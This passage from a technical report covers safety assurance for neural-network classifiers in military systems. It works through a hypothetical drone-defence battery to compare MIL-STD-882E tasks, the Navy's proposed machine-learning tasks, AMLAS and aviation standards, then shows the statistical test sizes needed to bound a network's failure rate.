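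Tests of ordinary code can miss errors in the same way, since one test of a branch does not prove that the branch is right for every input. But a programmer normally wrote each branch for a reason, and a tester can find the requirement behind it and use it to choose further tests. No requirement states what unit 2 is for. A reader can work that out here from three lines of arithmetic, but doing so is not feasible for a network with thousands of units.

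In the Navy's study of package-delivery robots, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards concluded that full top-level tasking "would likely be impossible" for a learned function that could cause a catastrophic mishap. They named MC/DC as an example of the code analysis that SwCI 1 adds. Taken literally, this conclusion is too pessimistic, because a programme could complete MC/DC on the inference code in an afternoon. But the result would provide almost no evidence about the labels. Completing the task this way may be worse than leaving it undone, because a programme has to report a missing SwCI 1 task as a high risk, whereas 100 per cent coverage looks like good evidence.

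### What remains at SwCI 2

Giving a learned function less control, as the Navy team recommended, can lower it to SwCI 2. In the guide, this removes only five tasks:

1. Analysing every path through the safety functions and looking for unused code
2. Checking that every variable and statement has a predefined behaviour
3. Walking through the safety-critical code in detail
4. Inspecting the code for ways it could contribute to faults
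5. Achieving MC/DC

A neural network is least able to meet these tasks, so removing them helps. But the requirements, architecture and design analyses remain, along with several tasks that involve the code.

| Task | Levels | What it means for the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace safety requirements to the architecture | SwCI 1 to 4 | Engineers can trace them only to the network as a whole. |
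| Trace code to safety requirements | SwCI 1 to 3 | Every requirement about labels leads to the same weights. |
| Repeat all tests of an updated safety function | SwCI 1 to 3 | This works, but retraining can change every weight, so no label is exempt. |
| Cover every condition and decision | SwCI 1 and 2 | A few tracks are enough, and they reveal little about the labels. |
| Test abnormal and out-of-range inputs | SwCI 1 and 2 | This works for an impossible speed, but not for an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values. |
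| Validate simulations against real hardware and data | SwCI 1 and 2 | This works, and it is especially important if simulated tracks are part of the test set. |

The Navy team seems to have recognised the wider problem. One question it collected at the start of its study was what it would mean to analyse architecture, design or code when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network. Moving to SwCI 2 resolves this only for code. At SwCI 3, engineers still have to decide what it means to analyse a network's requirements and architecture.

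A programme can adapt the guide's tasks if the buyer and developer agree. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities recommend changing the levels at which a task applies, and rewording the task only as a last resort. For a neural network, however, rewording is probably better. Removing the requirement to trace code would leave nothing in its place, whereas a reworded task could require engineers to trace each safety requirement to the training examples and tests that support it. The Department of Defense also advises that any adapted set of tasks should meet or exceed the standard's list, so it would be hard to justify deleting the tasks a network cannot meet.

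### Confidence without a failure rate

Some engineers object to the level-of-rigor approach even for ordinary software. Hegna (2019), a retired safety and reliability engineer, argues in *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification* that the military standard confuses the quality of a development process with the safety of the product. Hegna calls the work "experienced but non-scholarly advocacy". The main complaint is that hardware and software hazards are measured in ways that can't be compared. If the battery's engineers estimate that stray current will ignite a rocket once in two million loadings, and that the launch software has passed 103 tasks, a manager with money for one improvement cannot tell which hazard is worse.

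The objection is strong because the standard gives no figures linking completed tasks to a failure rate. The Department of Defense's handbook states that this approach does not determine the probability of hazards caused by software. It says that each task helps make a mishap less likely, but calls the reduction a "qualitative engineering judgment". The car standard rests on a similar principle, which Salay and Czarnecki describe as the belief that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, without anyone having to measure the error rate.

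The Department of Defense answers that the tasks provide confidence, not a probability, and reduce the number of faults that could contribute to a hazard. This is a reasonable defence for ordinary code. Requiring a failure rate might only encourage engineers to invent one, and the tasks can remove faults without it. For example, a reviewer who checks code against its requirement may find a reversed comparison. Correcting it removes that fault from every copy of the program, even though nobody knows how many others remain.

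Review is a much weaker defence for a network, because the reviewer has no lines of code to compare with the requirement. Completing all 103 tasks could justify more confidence in the inference code, the interfaces and the record-keeping, but confidence in the network's labels would still depend almost entirely on its test results.

Hegna's alternative may therefore suit networks better than the standard's approach. Engineers would test the software on a random sample of the situations that arise in use, accept no failures, and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level. They would not need to interpret the network's weights, but the sample would have to match real use, so distribution shift remains a problem.

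## Assurance tasks designed for machine learning

Reading a neural network's weights reveals little, so assurance tasks need to examine its data, training and tests instead. Engineers in the US Navy, at the University of York and on aviation committees have drafted such tasks, but the US military safety standard still does not include any.

### The delayed revision of MIL-STD-882E

The Air Force drafted a replacement standard, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Green quotes its cover letter, which called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". The draft extended the software safety process to machine learning and defined some tasks for contractors. It also proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Criticality Index", but the Air Force had not finished the index or the matrix behind it.

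A network with fixed weights is normally deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The old assumption that software is deterministic is therefore not the real difficulty, although the letter gave it as the cause.

The Navy's delivery-robot study found that machine learning leaves a function's criticality index unchanged, so a separate index may not be necessary. But the standard lacks a set of tasks that engineers can usefully carry out on a network once they have that rating.

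A different question soon arose over the draft: whether the Department of Defense should have its own safety standard at all. US law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where practical. A joint working group identified 31 candidates and, according to Hales, found only one that might be suitable. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because the standard had no mandatory risk matrix. The council that oversees defence standards then told the group to send a formal enquiry to standards bodies. In October 2024, 19 months later, DeLuca and Vega reported that the group had drafted the enquiry but not yet sent it. They said the Air Force would publish MIL-STD-882F in increments if the group recommended a revision and the council approved it.

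The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* web page still listed the update as current work in September 2025, and GlobalSpec still showed MIL-STD-882E as the current edition in June 2026. A programme starting now should plan to use the existing standard and write its own machine-learning tasks into the contract.

Other official guidance is thin. In an advisory for aircraft programmes, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), the US Air Force warned that learned functions typically do not meet all of its expectations for verifying software. It told programmes that they might need a special architecture and a tailored set of requirements, and should consult its specialists early. The advisory applies to every version of the airworthiness handbook, presumably including the edition of 29 May 2026 described in *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness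 Certification Criteria* (2026), a notice from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace. The Department of Defense (2024) has also presented courses on AI for safety engineers, but training does not specify what evidence a contractor should deliver.

### The Navy's fourteen tasks

The most detailed American proposal came out of the delivery-robot study. Nagy lists fourteen tasks across five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code, and test and evaluation.

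| Task | What the developers do | Stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Function type | Decide whether the function counts as learned | Requirements |
| 2. Need for learning | Explain why conventional code would not do | Requirements |
| 3. Need for autonomy | Explain why the function cannot have more supervision | Requirements |
| 4. Development practice | Answer ten questions, such as whether the training data match the mission | Requirements, architecture, test |
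| 5. Training set alignment test | Compare the importance of each measurement with how often it occurs in the training data | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 6. Source-to-attribute ratios | Work out how much of the training data contains the most important measurements | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 7. Data practice | Discuss whether the data are plentiful, accurate and noisy enough | Requirements, architecture, code |
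| 8. Test data | Set aside random test examples before any developer uses them | Requirements, test |
| 9. Missing and sparse data | Set targets for incomplete examples and record the actual figures | Requirements, design, test |
| 10. Confusion matrix | Count how often each class receives each label | Design, test |
| 11. Threshold analysis | Show how the errors change as the score threshold moves | Design, code, test |
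| 12. Bias and variance | Look for a model that is neither too simple nor too closely fitted to its examples | Design |
| 13. Subsystem hazard analysis | Add machine-learning aspects to the hazard table | Design, code, test |
| 14. Algorithm practice | Discuss good practice in developing the algorithm | Design, code, test |

The battery's engineers would probably learn most from Task 10. A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each label, so the battery's five classes give 25 counts. Engineers can look directly at the four counts of other classes mislabeled "hostile drone".

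Task 11 deals with the score a track needs before the battery treats it as hostile. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 the network catches 98 per cent of drones but also labels 2 per cent of civilian aircraft as drones. At 0.95 it catches 90 per cent of drones and mislabels 0.1 per cent of civilian aircraft. Plotting such pairs for every threshold gives a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The full curve is more useful than the area under it, the single number developers often report instead, because the area also reflects performance at thresholds no reasonable commander would use.

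Which tasks apply depends on how much confidence the programme wants in the function. The table below shows the number of tasks Nagy lists for each stage. A task repeated at three stages counts three times in the last column.

| Confidence level | Stages | Different tasks | Tasks including repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Highly confident | All five | 14 | 32 |
| 2, Most confident | All except code | 14 | 26 |
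| 3, Confident | Requirements, architecture, test | 11 | 18 |
| 4, Somewhat confident | Requirements, test | 11 | 14 |
| 5, Minimally confident | Requirements | 4 | 4 |

These levels drop the code stage first and the design stage next, as the standard's own list does. This causes a problem for a learned function, because the code stage is when developers measure the finished training set against the targets in tasks 5 and 6. A programme at level 2 would set and review those targets but skip the measurement. Task 9 would catch some of the shortfall, but the measurement takes little computing time, so level 2 should include it too.

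Level 3 also omits the subsystem hazard analysis task, which is hard to defend, because a function needs that analysis whether or not its developers want to be "most confident". The levels are defined by how much confidence somebody wants, so managers under schedule pressure could choose a less demanding level. Tying each level to a criticality index in the contract would prevent this.

### The AI Development Plan

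A defence contract includes a list of the documents that the contractor must deliver. Nagy proposes adding an *AI Development Plan*, because ordinary software plans have no common structure and no official guidance covers the quality or quantity of training data. The plan consists of five reports:

- The justification report covers tasks 1 to 3.
- The best-practices report covers task 4, including how the training data match the mission and what happens when inputs are missing.
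- The measurement report covers tasks 5 to 7.
- The test readiness report covers task 8 and records which version of the data produced which version of the model.
- The missing and sparse data tables cover task 9. They set targets for the measurements available in each class, the share of examples that contain them, the success rate when some are absent, and the balance between classes.

Some of Nagy's advice needs care. Nagy suggests that if real recordings are scarce, they should go to testing first, perhaps all of them. For the battery, this would give a fair test of a network that had learned about air ambulances only from a simulator. Dividing the recordings between training and testing by flight, so that no flight appears in both sets, would usually be better. Nagy also advises making the classes about equal in size. That makes sense for training, but if the test set is balanced too,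 its average error rate no longer describes a normal day over the airfield, and engineers should report the error rate for each class separately.

The plan ends at task 9, so a buyer who orders only the plan receives five reports on preparing the network and no confusion matrix. The success-rate table provides some of the missing information, but it may not show which wrong label a helicopter received. For a weapon, the buyer should also order task 10.

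### Two tasks applied to the battery

Suppose the battery's civilian-aircraft class contains 20,000 training tracks, all of helicopters. For the training set alignment test, the engineers grade five measurements by how much they should matter in recognising a helicopter, with 5 as the most important. They then grade the same measurements by how many of the tracks contain them.

| Measurement | Importance grade | Share of tracks with a usable value | Frequency grade | Difference |
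| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotor flicker | 5 | 60% | 1 | 4 |
| Speed | 4 | 100% | 5 | 1 |
| Height | 3 | 98% | 4 | 1 |
| Echo strength | 2 | 95% | 3 | 1 |
| Rate of turn | 1 | 90% | 2 | 1 |

Nagy turns the comparison into a score out of 10 and suggests that it is reasonable to expect more than 5, or perhaps 7.5. In a simple version of the score, the differences add up to 8 out of a possible 12, so the agreement is 4 out of 12, or 3.3 out of 10. The training set fails because the most important measurement is the one most often missing.

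The engineers still have to find out what the low score means. Perhaps the radar can measure rotor flicker only within 3 kilometres, and the test pilots flew most of their helicopters farther out. If the battery will make its decisions at close range, the training set is wrong and needs more close flights. If it will decide at long range, the training set is realistic but the ranking is wrong, because the network cannot rely on a measurement it will seldom receive.

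A high score would not prove much either. The test counts how often a measurement is present, so 20,000 recordings of one helicopter flying in a straight line could score 10.

The source-to-attribute ratios in task 6 look at the same data from another side. Suppose the engineers treat rotor flicker and speed as the primary measurements. They calculate two ratios:

σ = primary measurements / all measurements = 2/5 = 0.4

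δ = tracks with all the primary measurements / all tracks = 12,000/20,000 = 0.6

They plot the pair on a grid that the programme has divided into green, yellow and red zones. In the green zone, the developers show the data and the success rates. In the yellow zone, they must also justify why the network can cope with the unexpected. In the red zone, they must also explain how someone or something will supervise the network when unexpected events occur.

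If the pair falls in the yellow zone, the developers might test the network separately on tracks with and without rotor flicker. Suppose the network labels one helicopter in 2,000 as a hostile drone when the flicker is present, and one in 50 when it is absent. In a test set with the same proportions as the training data, the average would be about one in 120, which matches neither group's rate. The battery could then refuse to act on any "hostile drone" label that lacks a flicker measurement. This useful result would come from the separate tests, which the grid only prompted. The programme draws the zones itself, and Nagy offers no data on which ratios are safe.

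Training the network to manage without rotor flicker also has a drawback. Nagy warns that a network that tolerates missing data may be easier to deceive. If an enemy found a way to hide a drone's rotors from the radar, the drone would produce a kind of track that the developers had trained the network to accept.

### AMLAS

The University of York's method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), produces an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers work through six stages and write part of the argument at each. The claims in the last column are examples for the battery.

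| Stage | What the engineers do | Claim they must support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scope | Describe the battery, its surroundings and the network's role, and give the network its share of the safety requirements | These requirements cover the network's part in shooting down an aircraft |
| 2. Requirements | Turn that share into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Labelling fewer than one helicopter in 10,000 as hostile, including in rain, is good enough |
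| 3. Data | Specify and collect separate data for development, internal testing and verification | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| 4. Model learning | Train and compare models, and keep a log of the reasons for each choice | The chosen model meets the requirements on the internal test data |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently of its developers, on data they have not used | The model also meets the requirements on new data |
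| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test it within the battery and record its errors | The requirements still hold with a real radar, and the battery tolerates the errors that remain |

In stage 3, for example, the engineers might argue that the helicopter data are complete because they cover every model based within 100 kilometres, at every height and from every direction, and might support this with a table of counts. A reviewer who knows that a hospital is about to buy a new model can point out that the table has no counts for it. The engineers then have to collect more data, or go back to stage 1 and change the conditions in which the battery may operate.

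The main advantage of an assurance case over a list of tasks is that it links each result to the safety requirement that depends on it. With a list, a team can complete the training set alignment test, score 3.3 and file the result. In an assurance case, the same score leaves a claim without support, and a reviewer can see which requirement is affected. The two approaches combine well, because Nagy's measurements can serve as evidence in stages 3 to 5.

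The people who write assurance arguments usually want the system approved, and a well-written case can make thin evidence look adequate. AMLAS also doesn't set a fixed amount of evidence for each level of criticality, so an engineer with a function at SwCI 1 still has to persuade a reviewer that one helicopter in 10,000 was the right figure and that the test could detect a worse one.

### British objectives and policy

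The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems as SCSC-153B. The objectives cover the learned computation, the architecture around it and the whole platform. Developers should, for example, control how they acquire data, protect against distribution shift, choose a suitable type of algorithm and test it with adequate coverage.

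SCSC-153B suggests techniques for meeting its objectives, and these vary with the criticality of the function. In this respect it is closer than AMLAS to the American level-of-rigor approach, and it could help a programme replace a task such as MC/DC with one suited to a neural network. It is still hard to decide what coverage is "adequate".

The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* is a policy for the armed forces and their suppliers. It calls for a "pragmatic approach" to deciding which systems it covers and ties the decision to existing risk management. Its examples include recognition software in surveillance systems, reinforcement learning in command systems, and large language models. The battery's classifier and its text summariser would almost certainly qualify. This approach seems better than the Navy's definition of an "AI Type", which includes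 even a regression line. However, it relies on judgement, so teams on two programmes may decide differently.

### Assurance cases in the US

American defence officials have also become interested in assurance cases. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a claims-based process and a set of definitions to help the Department of Defense field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. A team identifies what has to be true for a particular use, then gathers evidence for it. This could help the battery's engineers avoid presenting MC/DC on the inference code as evidence about the labels.

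The Department has not agreed on what counts as enough evidence. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that each armed service sets its own thresholds, including sample sizes and accepted statistical methods. No joint standard sets the form of the assurance argument or the acceptable level of risk. If the Air Force certified the battery's network, the Army would not have to read the Air Force's assurance case.

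DoDM 5000.101, a 2024 test manual, requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Task 8 and the fifth stage of AMLAS serve much the same purpose, so independent test data is probably the least controversial requirement a programme could write into a contract.

More rules may follow, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Department to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. But a January 2026 memorandum from the Secretary of War calls for the latest models to be available within 30 days of public release, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Courtney quotes its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

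Replacing the battery's language model every few months would make most of the test evidence out of date each time. The safety tasks come from a military standard and a contract, so the board could presumably waive them.

### The aviation standard

The most ambitious project is in civil aviation, where SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. They put a draft out for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. Their presentation that month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. It is unclear whether they met that date and which of aviation's levels A to E the final text covers. EUROCAE plans several companion papers with target dates up to June 2027. One examines gaps in the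 standard for reinforcement learning, so the first edition is unlikely to settle much for weapon programmes that use that technique.

The draft adopts the *ML constituent*, a unit that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency introduced. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, defines it as a bounded collection of hardware or software items, at least one of which contains a learned model. In the battery, the constituent could consist of the weights, the inference code, the program that scales the measurements and the filter that rejects blank values. Engineers could require the whole constituent to recognise civilian aircraft and check with data whether it does, while still reviewing its conventional items line by line.

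European regulators use the term *learning assurance* for the work that supports such a requirement. It aims to provide confidence that the training data are correct and complete, and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that developers want learned functions for jobs that conventional engineering cannot readily do, such as seeing in poor visibility. Complete data are hardest to collect for those same jobs.

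### Claims to the highest level

One aviation study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), does attempt the top level.

 It works through an imaginary system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. "DAL A" is civil aviation's Level A, the most demanding. The study builds its argument on three *overarching properties*:

- Intent: the written description of the system's behaviour captures what people need from it.
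- Correctness: the system behaves as described in all foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything else the system does causes no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity suits a network well because it covers behaviour that nobody asked for, such as the battery's labelling of weather balloons. But the study also includes requirements to contain a component whose behaviour engineers may be unable to predict, so part of its case depends on the design around the network. It is also a worked example, which falls far short of a regulator's approval.

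The top level in the Navy's proposal is "highly confident", which a programme reaches by completing all fourteen tasks at all five stages. Yet Nagy writes that a model's behaviour on unanticipated inputs "cannot be trusted", that such inputs can cause radical failures in deep networks, and that war always brings surprises. The confidence can therefore extend only to conditions the developers foresaw, which is a large limitation for a weapon used against an enemy that chooses what to fly.

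### Evidence that the tasks reduce errors

Nobody seems to have measured whether networks fail less often when their developers complete one of these lists. Nagy reports that problems with training data cause rework, cost overruns and delays, but gives no figures for errors before and after the tasks. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which follows three years of work on the aviation problem, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned functions with confidence.

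A confusion matrix, a threshold curve and an independent test set measure a network without changing it, so they reduce errors only if somebody acts on a bad result by retraining the network, restricting its use or cancelling it. Correcting labels, adding recordings of rare aircraft and including incomplete tracks change the network itself. There are good reasons to expect these tasks to reduce errors, though how much will vary from one network to the next.

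A programme could test whether these tasks work more easily than it could with conventional code, because a network can be retrained with and without them, whereas nobody can ask the same programmers to write the launch software again without a code review. The battery's developers can train the network ten times on the original data and ten times on data improved through tasks 5, 6 and 9, starting from different random weights each time. If the improved data reduce the share of civilian aircraft labelled as hostile on the same independent test tracks, the programme has good reason to include the tasks in the contract. The comparison would take some computing time and would apply only to conditions like those in the test, but it would provide better evidence than any of the schemes now does.

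## How much testing the top level would need

The failure-free random test that Hegna proposes can put an upper limit on a network's failure rate, which no list of assurance tasks does. For the drone-defence battery, one trial could be one civilian aircraft flying past the radar, and the network would fail if it labelled the aircraft a "hostile drone". The launcher can stay disconnected because the trial only has to show how the network labels the aircraft.

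### The size of a test without failures

Suppose the network mislabels each civilian aircraft with probability p, and the trials are independent. It labels one aircraft correctly with probability 1 − p, and n aircraft in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad network can therefore pass by luck. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, engineers choose n so that a network exactly at the limit would pass with a chance of at most 1 − C:

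(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the size of the test:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95 per cent confidence this is close to 3/p. The last column below assumes that one battery watches ten civilian aircraft an hour, day and night.

| Limit on failures per aircraft | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the test with no failure |
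| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 470 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,700 | 12 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | 47 billion | 342,000 years |

The top criticality level has no failure rate attached, so a programme has to take one from elsewhere. One option is one in a million, the military standard's figure for "improbable". Another is one in 10 billion per aircraft, which at ten aircraft an hour corresponds to the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that traffic rate, a hundred batteries observing aircraft simultaneously could finish the test for one in a million in four months, if somebody could establish what each of the 3.0 million aircraft was.

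The third column applies only if the programme decides in advance to tolerate one failure. A network at the limit then passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 4.7/p. If the programme instead plans for 2,995 trials and extends the test to 4,742 after seeing a failure, a network at the limit has two ways to pass and does so 7.6 per cent of the time.

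Retraining the network after a failure increases the testing needed, because the count of tests returns to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested.

Live firings cannot supply these numbers. If a programme fires 30 interceptors and every engagement goes correctly, it can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 9.5 per cent of engagements would go wrong. Three hundred firings without an error would lower that limit to 1 per cent. Firings are still necessary for testing the missile, fuze and launcher, but most evidence about the labels has to come from aircraft that are not fired at.

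### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait to see one failure of a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. The wait is 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. With 10,000 copies, a test that gives reasonable protection against wrong conclusions takes 342 years.

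They also examined *reliability growth models*, in which engineers correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first correction and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because rare faults appear last.

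In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free run says about the future. For an observer with no other information, they found that the chance of a further t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 good hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and one chance in ten of lasting another 9,000.

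Butler and Finelli accept that testing may be enough for some systems that are quick to test. They calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough even for their target if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. The battery's network is also quick to test, since a computer could probably run it on a million recorded tracks in under an hour, but the programme doesn't have a million independent tracks with known identities.

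Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and say that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts now concern the test equipment and the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether each answer was right. They also reject the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Ashmore (2014), writing from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. For the battery, a failure rate of one in 1,000 looks achievable, but one in a million does not.

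### Counting what engineers knew before the test

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of trials by combining the test with earlier evidence. They normally require a complete *prior*, a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which an assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p. The method then finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with this statement would give after the test.

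If the test produces no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. Bayes' theorem then gives:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For a limit of one in 1,000 and a goal of one in 10,000, reaching 95 per cent takes the following number of trials.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Failure-free trials needed |
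| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The figure in the first row is higher than the simple formula's 2,995 trials, partly because the method uses the worst case for everything the assessor left unspecified. Confidence also means different things in the two methods. In the simple formula it limits how often a bad network would pass, whereas in the Bayesian method it is the probability that this network is good.

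Prior evidence helps less when the rates are very low. For a limit of one in a million and a goal of one in ten million, every figure in the table grows a thousandfold. An assessor who starts at 80 per cent still needs 1.7 million trials, and only one who is nearly convinced before testing needs far fewer.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could be based on the record of similar systems, failure-free simulation, or verification of simple safety subsystems. A network has little record to use. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula by which a team that starts with no knowledge of its success rate, and then succeeds ten times out of ten, can expect its next product to succeed with probability 11/12, or 92 per cent. That would justify the third row of the table. But the team would need ten comparable networks, each known to mislabel fewer than one civilian aircraft in 10,000, and establishing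 that for a single network takes about 30,000 failure-free trials.

Completing the assurance tasks designed for machine learning does not justify a numerical prior either, because nobody has measured how much they reduce errors. A simple transponder check is a better basis, since engineers can verify it by conventional means. However, it supports a prior about mistaken launches by the whole battery, not about the network's labels, so the trials would have to count mistaken launches. Developers also cannot reuse evidence, such as a set of recordings, as the test if they used it to justify the prior.

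### How 3,000 tracks can shrink to 30

Suppose the engineers collect 3,000 tracks by recording 30 helicopter flights and cutting each into 100 pieces. If the network mislabels a helicopter once, it will probably do so again a few seconds later, when the speed, height and echo have hardly changed. A hundred pieces of one flight therefore reveal much less than a hundred flights. Statisticians correct for this with an *effective sample size*:

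effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of tracks per flight, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same flight. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the network gets each flight either all right or all wrong. Using the effective number in the zero-failure formula gives an approximate result, but it shows the scale of the problem.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of trials | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence |
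| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 1,508 | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the result 11 times weaker. If the test produces no errors, the engineers cannot use it to estimate ρ, because they cannot see whether errors cluster. Unless they have evidence about ρ from elsewhere, they should count flights instead of tracks. Even that overstates the evidence if the same pilot flew all 30 flights in the same helicopter.

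Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to include doubt about whether tests are independent. They found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can eventually lose confidence as successful tests accumulate, and that a few failures can sometimes be more reassuring than none. The likely explanation is that an unbroken run of successes could also come from unreliable software if the tests all resemble one another, and scattered failures make that possibility less plausible.

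### Simulated tracks

A simulator can produce 3.0 million helicopter passes, each with a known identity, at little cost, but the test measures how the network performs on a simulated radar. Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent sure that the simulator reproduces every feature of the echo that matters to the network. If they treat the simulated passes as worthless should the simulator miss any of those features, no number of passes can raise their confidence above 90 per cent.

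The engineers can check the simulator by recreating real flights in it and comparing the labels, but the zero-failure formula applies to this check too. If the labels agree on all 299 independent flights, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the simulator gives a different label on fewer than one flight in 100, which is weak support for a claim of one in a million.

Simulation is more useful for concentrating on rare cases. In *importance sampling*, engineers test rare situations more often than they occur, then correct the results for the difference. Suppose that one civilian track in 1,000 comes from a helicopter flying low behind a hill, and that the network mislabels one in 100 of these but no other tracks. In an ordinary random sample, the engineers would see one error in 100,000 tracks. If half of the simulated tracks are low helicopters, they would see one in 200. They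 multiply each error by 0.002, the true share of low helicopters divided by the simulated share, and recover the correct overall rate of one in 100,000.

This approach greatly reduces the testing needed, but its result depends on the estimate that low helicopters have a one-in-1,000 share. If a new hospital raises that share to one in 20, the true error rate becomes one in 2,000, which is 50 times the estimated rate. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such methods typically need validated simulation models or other detailed inputs.

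### A reliability model for learned components

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to learn more from each labelled example. Their model, which the British defence research laboratory helped to fund, estimates the probability that a network misclassifies a random input. It has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
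2. Estimate from recorded data how often inputs fall into each cell in use.
3. Feed the network random inputs from each cell and measure the share it mislabels.
4. Multiply each cell's error share by its frequency, and add up the results.

The team first tried the model on three artificial data sets in which each input consisted of two numbers.

| Data set | Error on the ordinary test set | Model's estimate |
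| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The estimates are lower than the test errors, in one case by a factor of almost ten. The team attributes this to the networks' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input seldom change the label. Another reason may be that many cells contain no labelled example, and for these the model takes the network's majority answer as the correct label. If the network mislabels everything in such a cell, the model records no errors there. The team acknowledges that treating the majority answer as correct is a strong assumption for a network that performs very badly in some regions, and suggests paying people to label more examples. In the battery, one of the cells without labelled examples could hold a type of helicopter that nobody had recorded.

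The published upper bounds also look too low. For the worked example, the paper lists a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.49 per cent, but its formula gives about 0.88 per cent for that variance. The published bound is correct only if the figure listed as the variance is a standard deviation.

Images have too many cells to examine them all, so for images the team compressed the data and sampled the cells. It applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a real ground robot that recognised traffic signs. Training on adversarial examples improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability. For the robot, the same training reduced average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the team warned that such a large loss could make the robot less reliable overall. The model is useful for comparing networks because it accounts for both accuracy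 and robustness, but its seven assumptions make it a poor basis for claiming a particular failure rate.

In these trials the model also counted all wrong labels together. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who know only the total number of failures, not their types, can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously. The battery's log therefore has to record how many wrong labels identified an aircraft as a hostile drone, not just a total such as "40 wrong labels".

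### When war changes the sample

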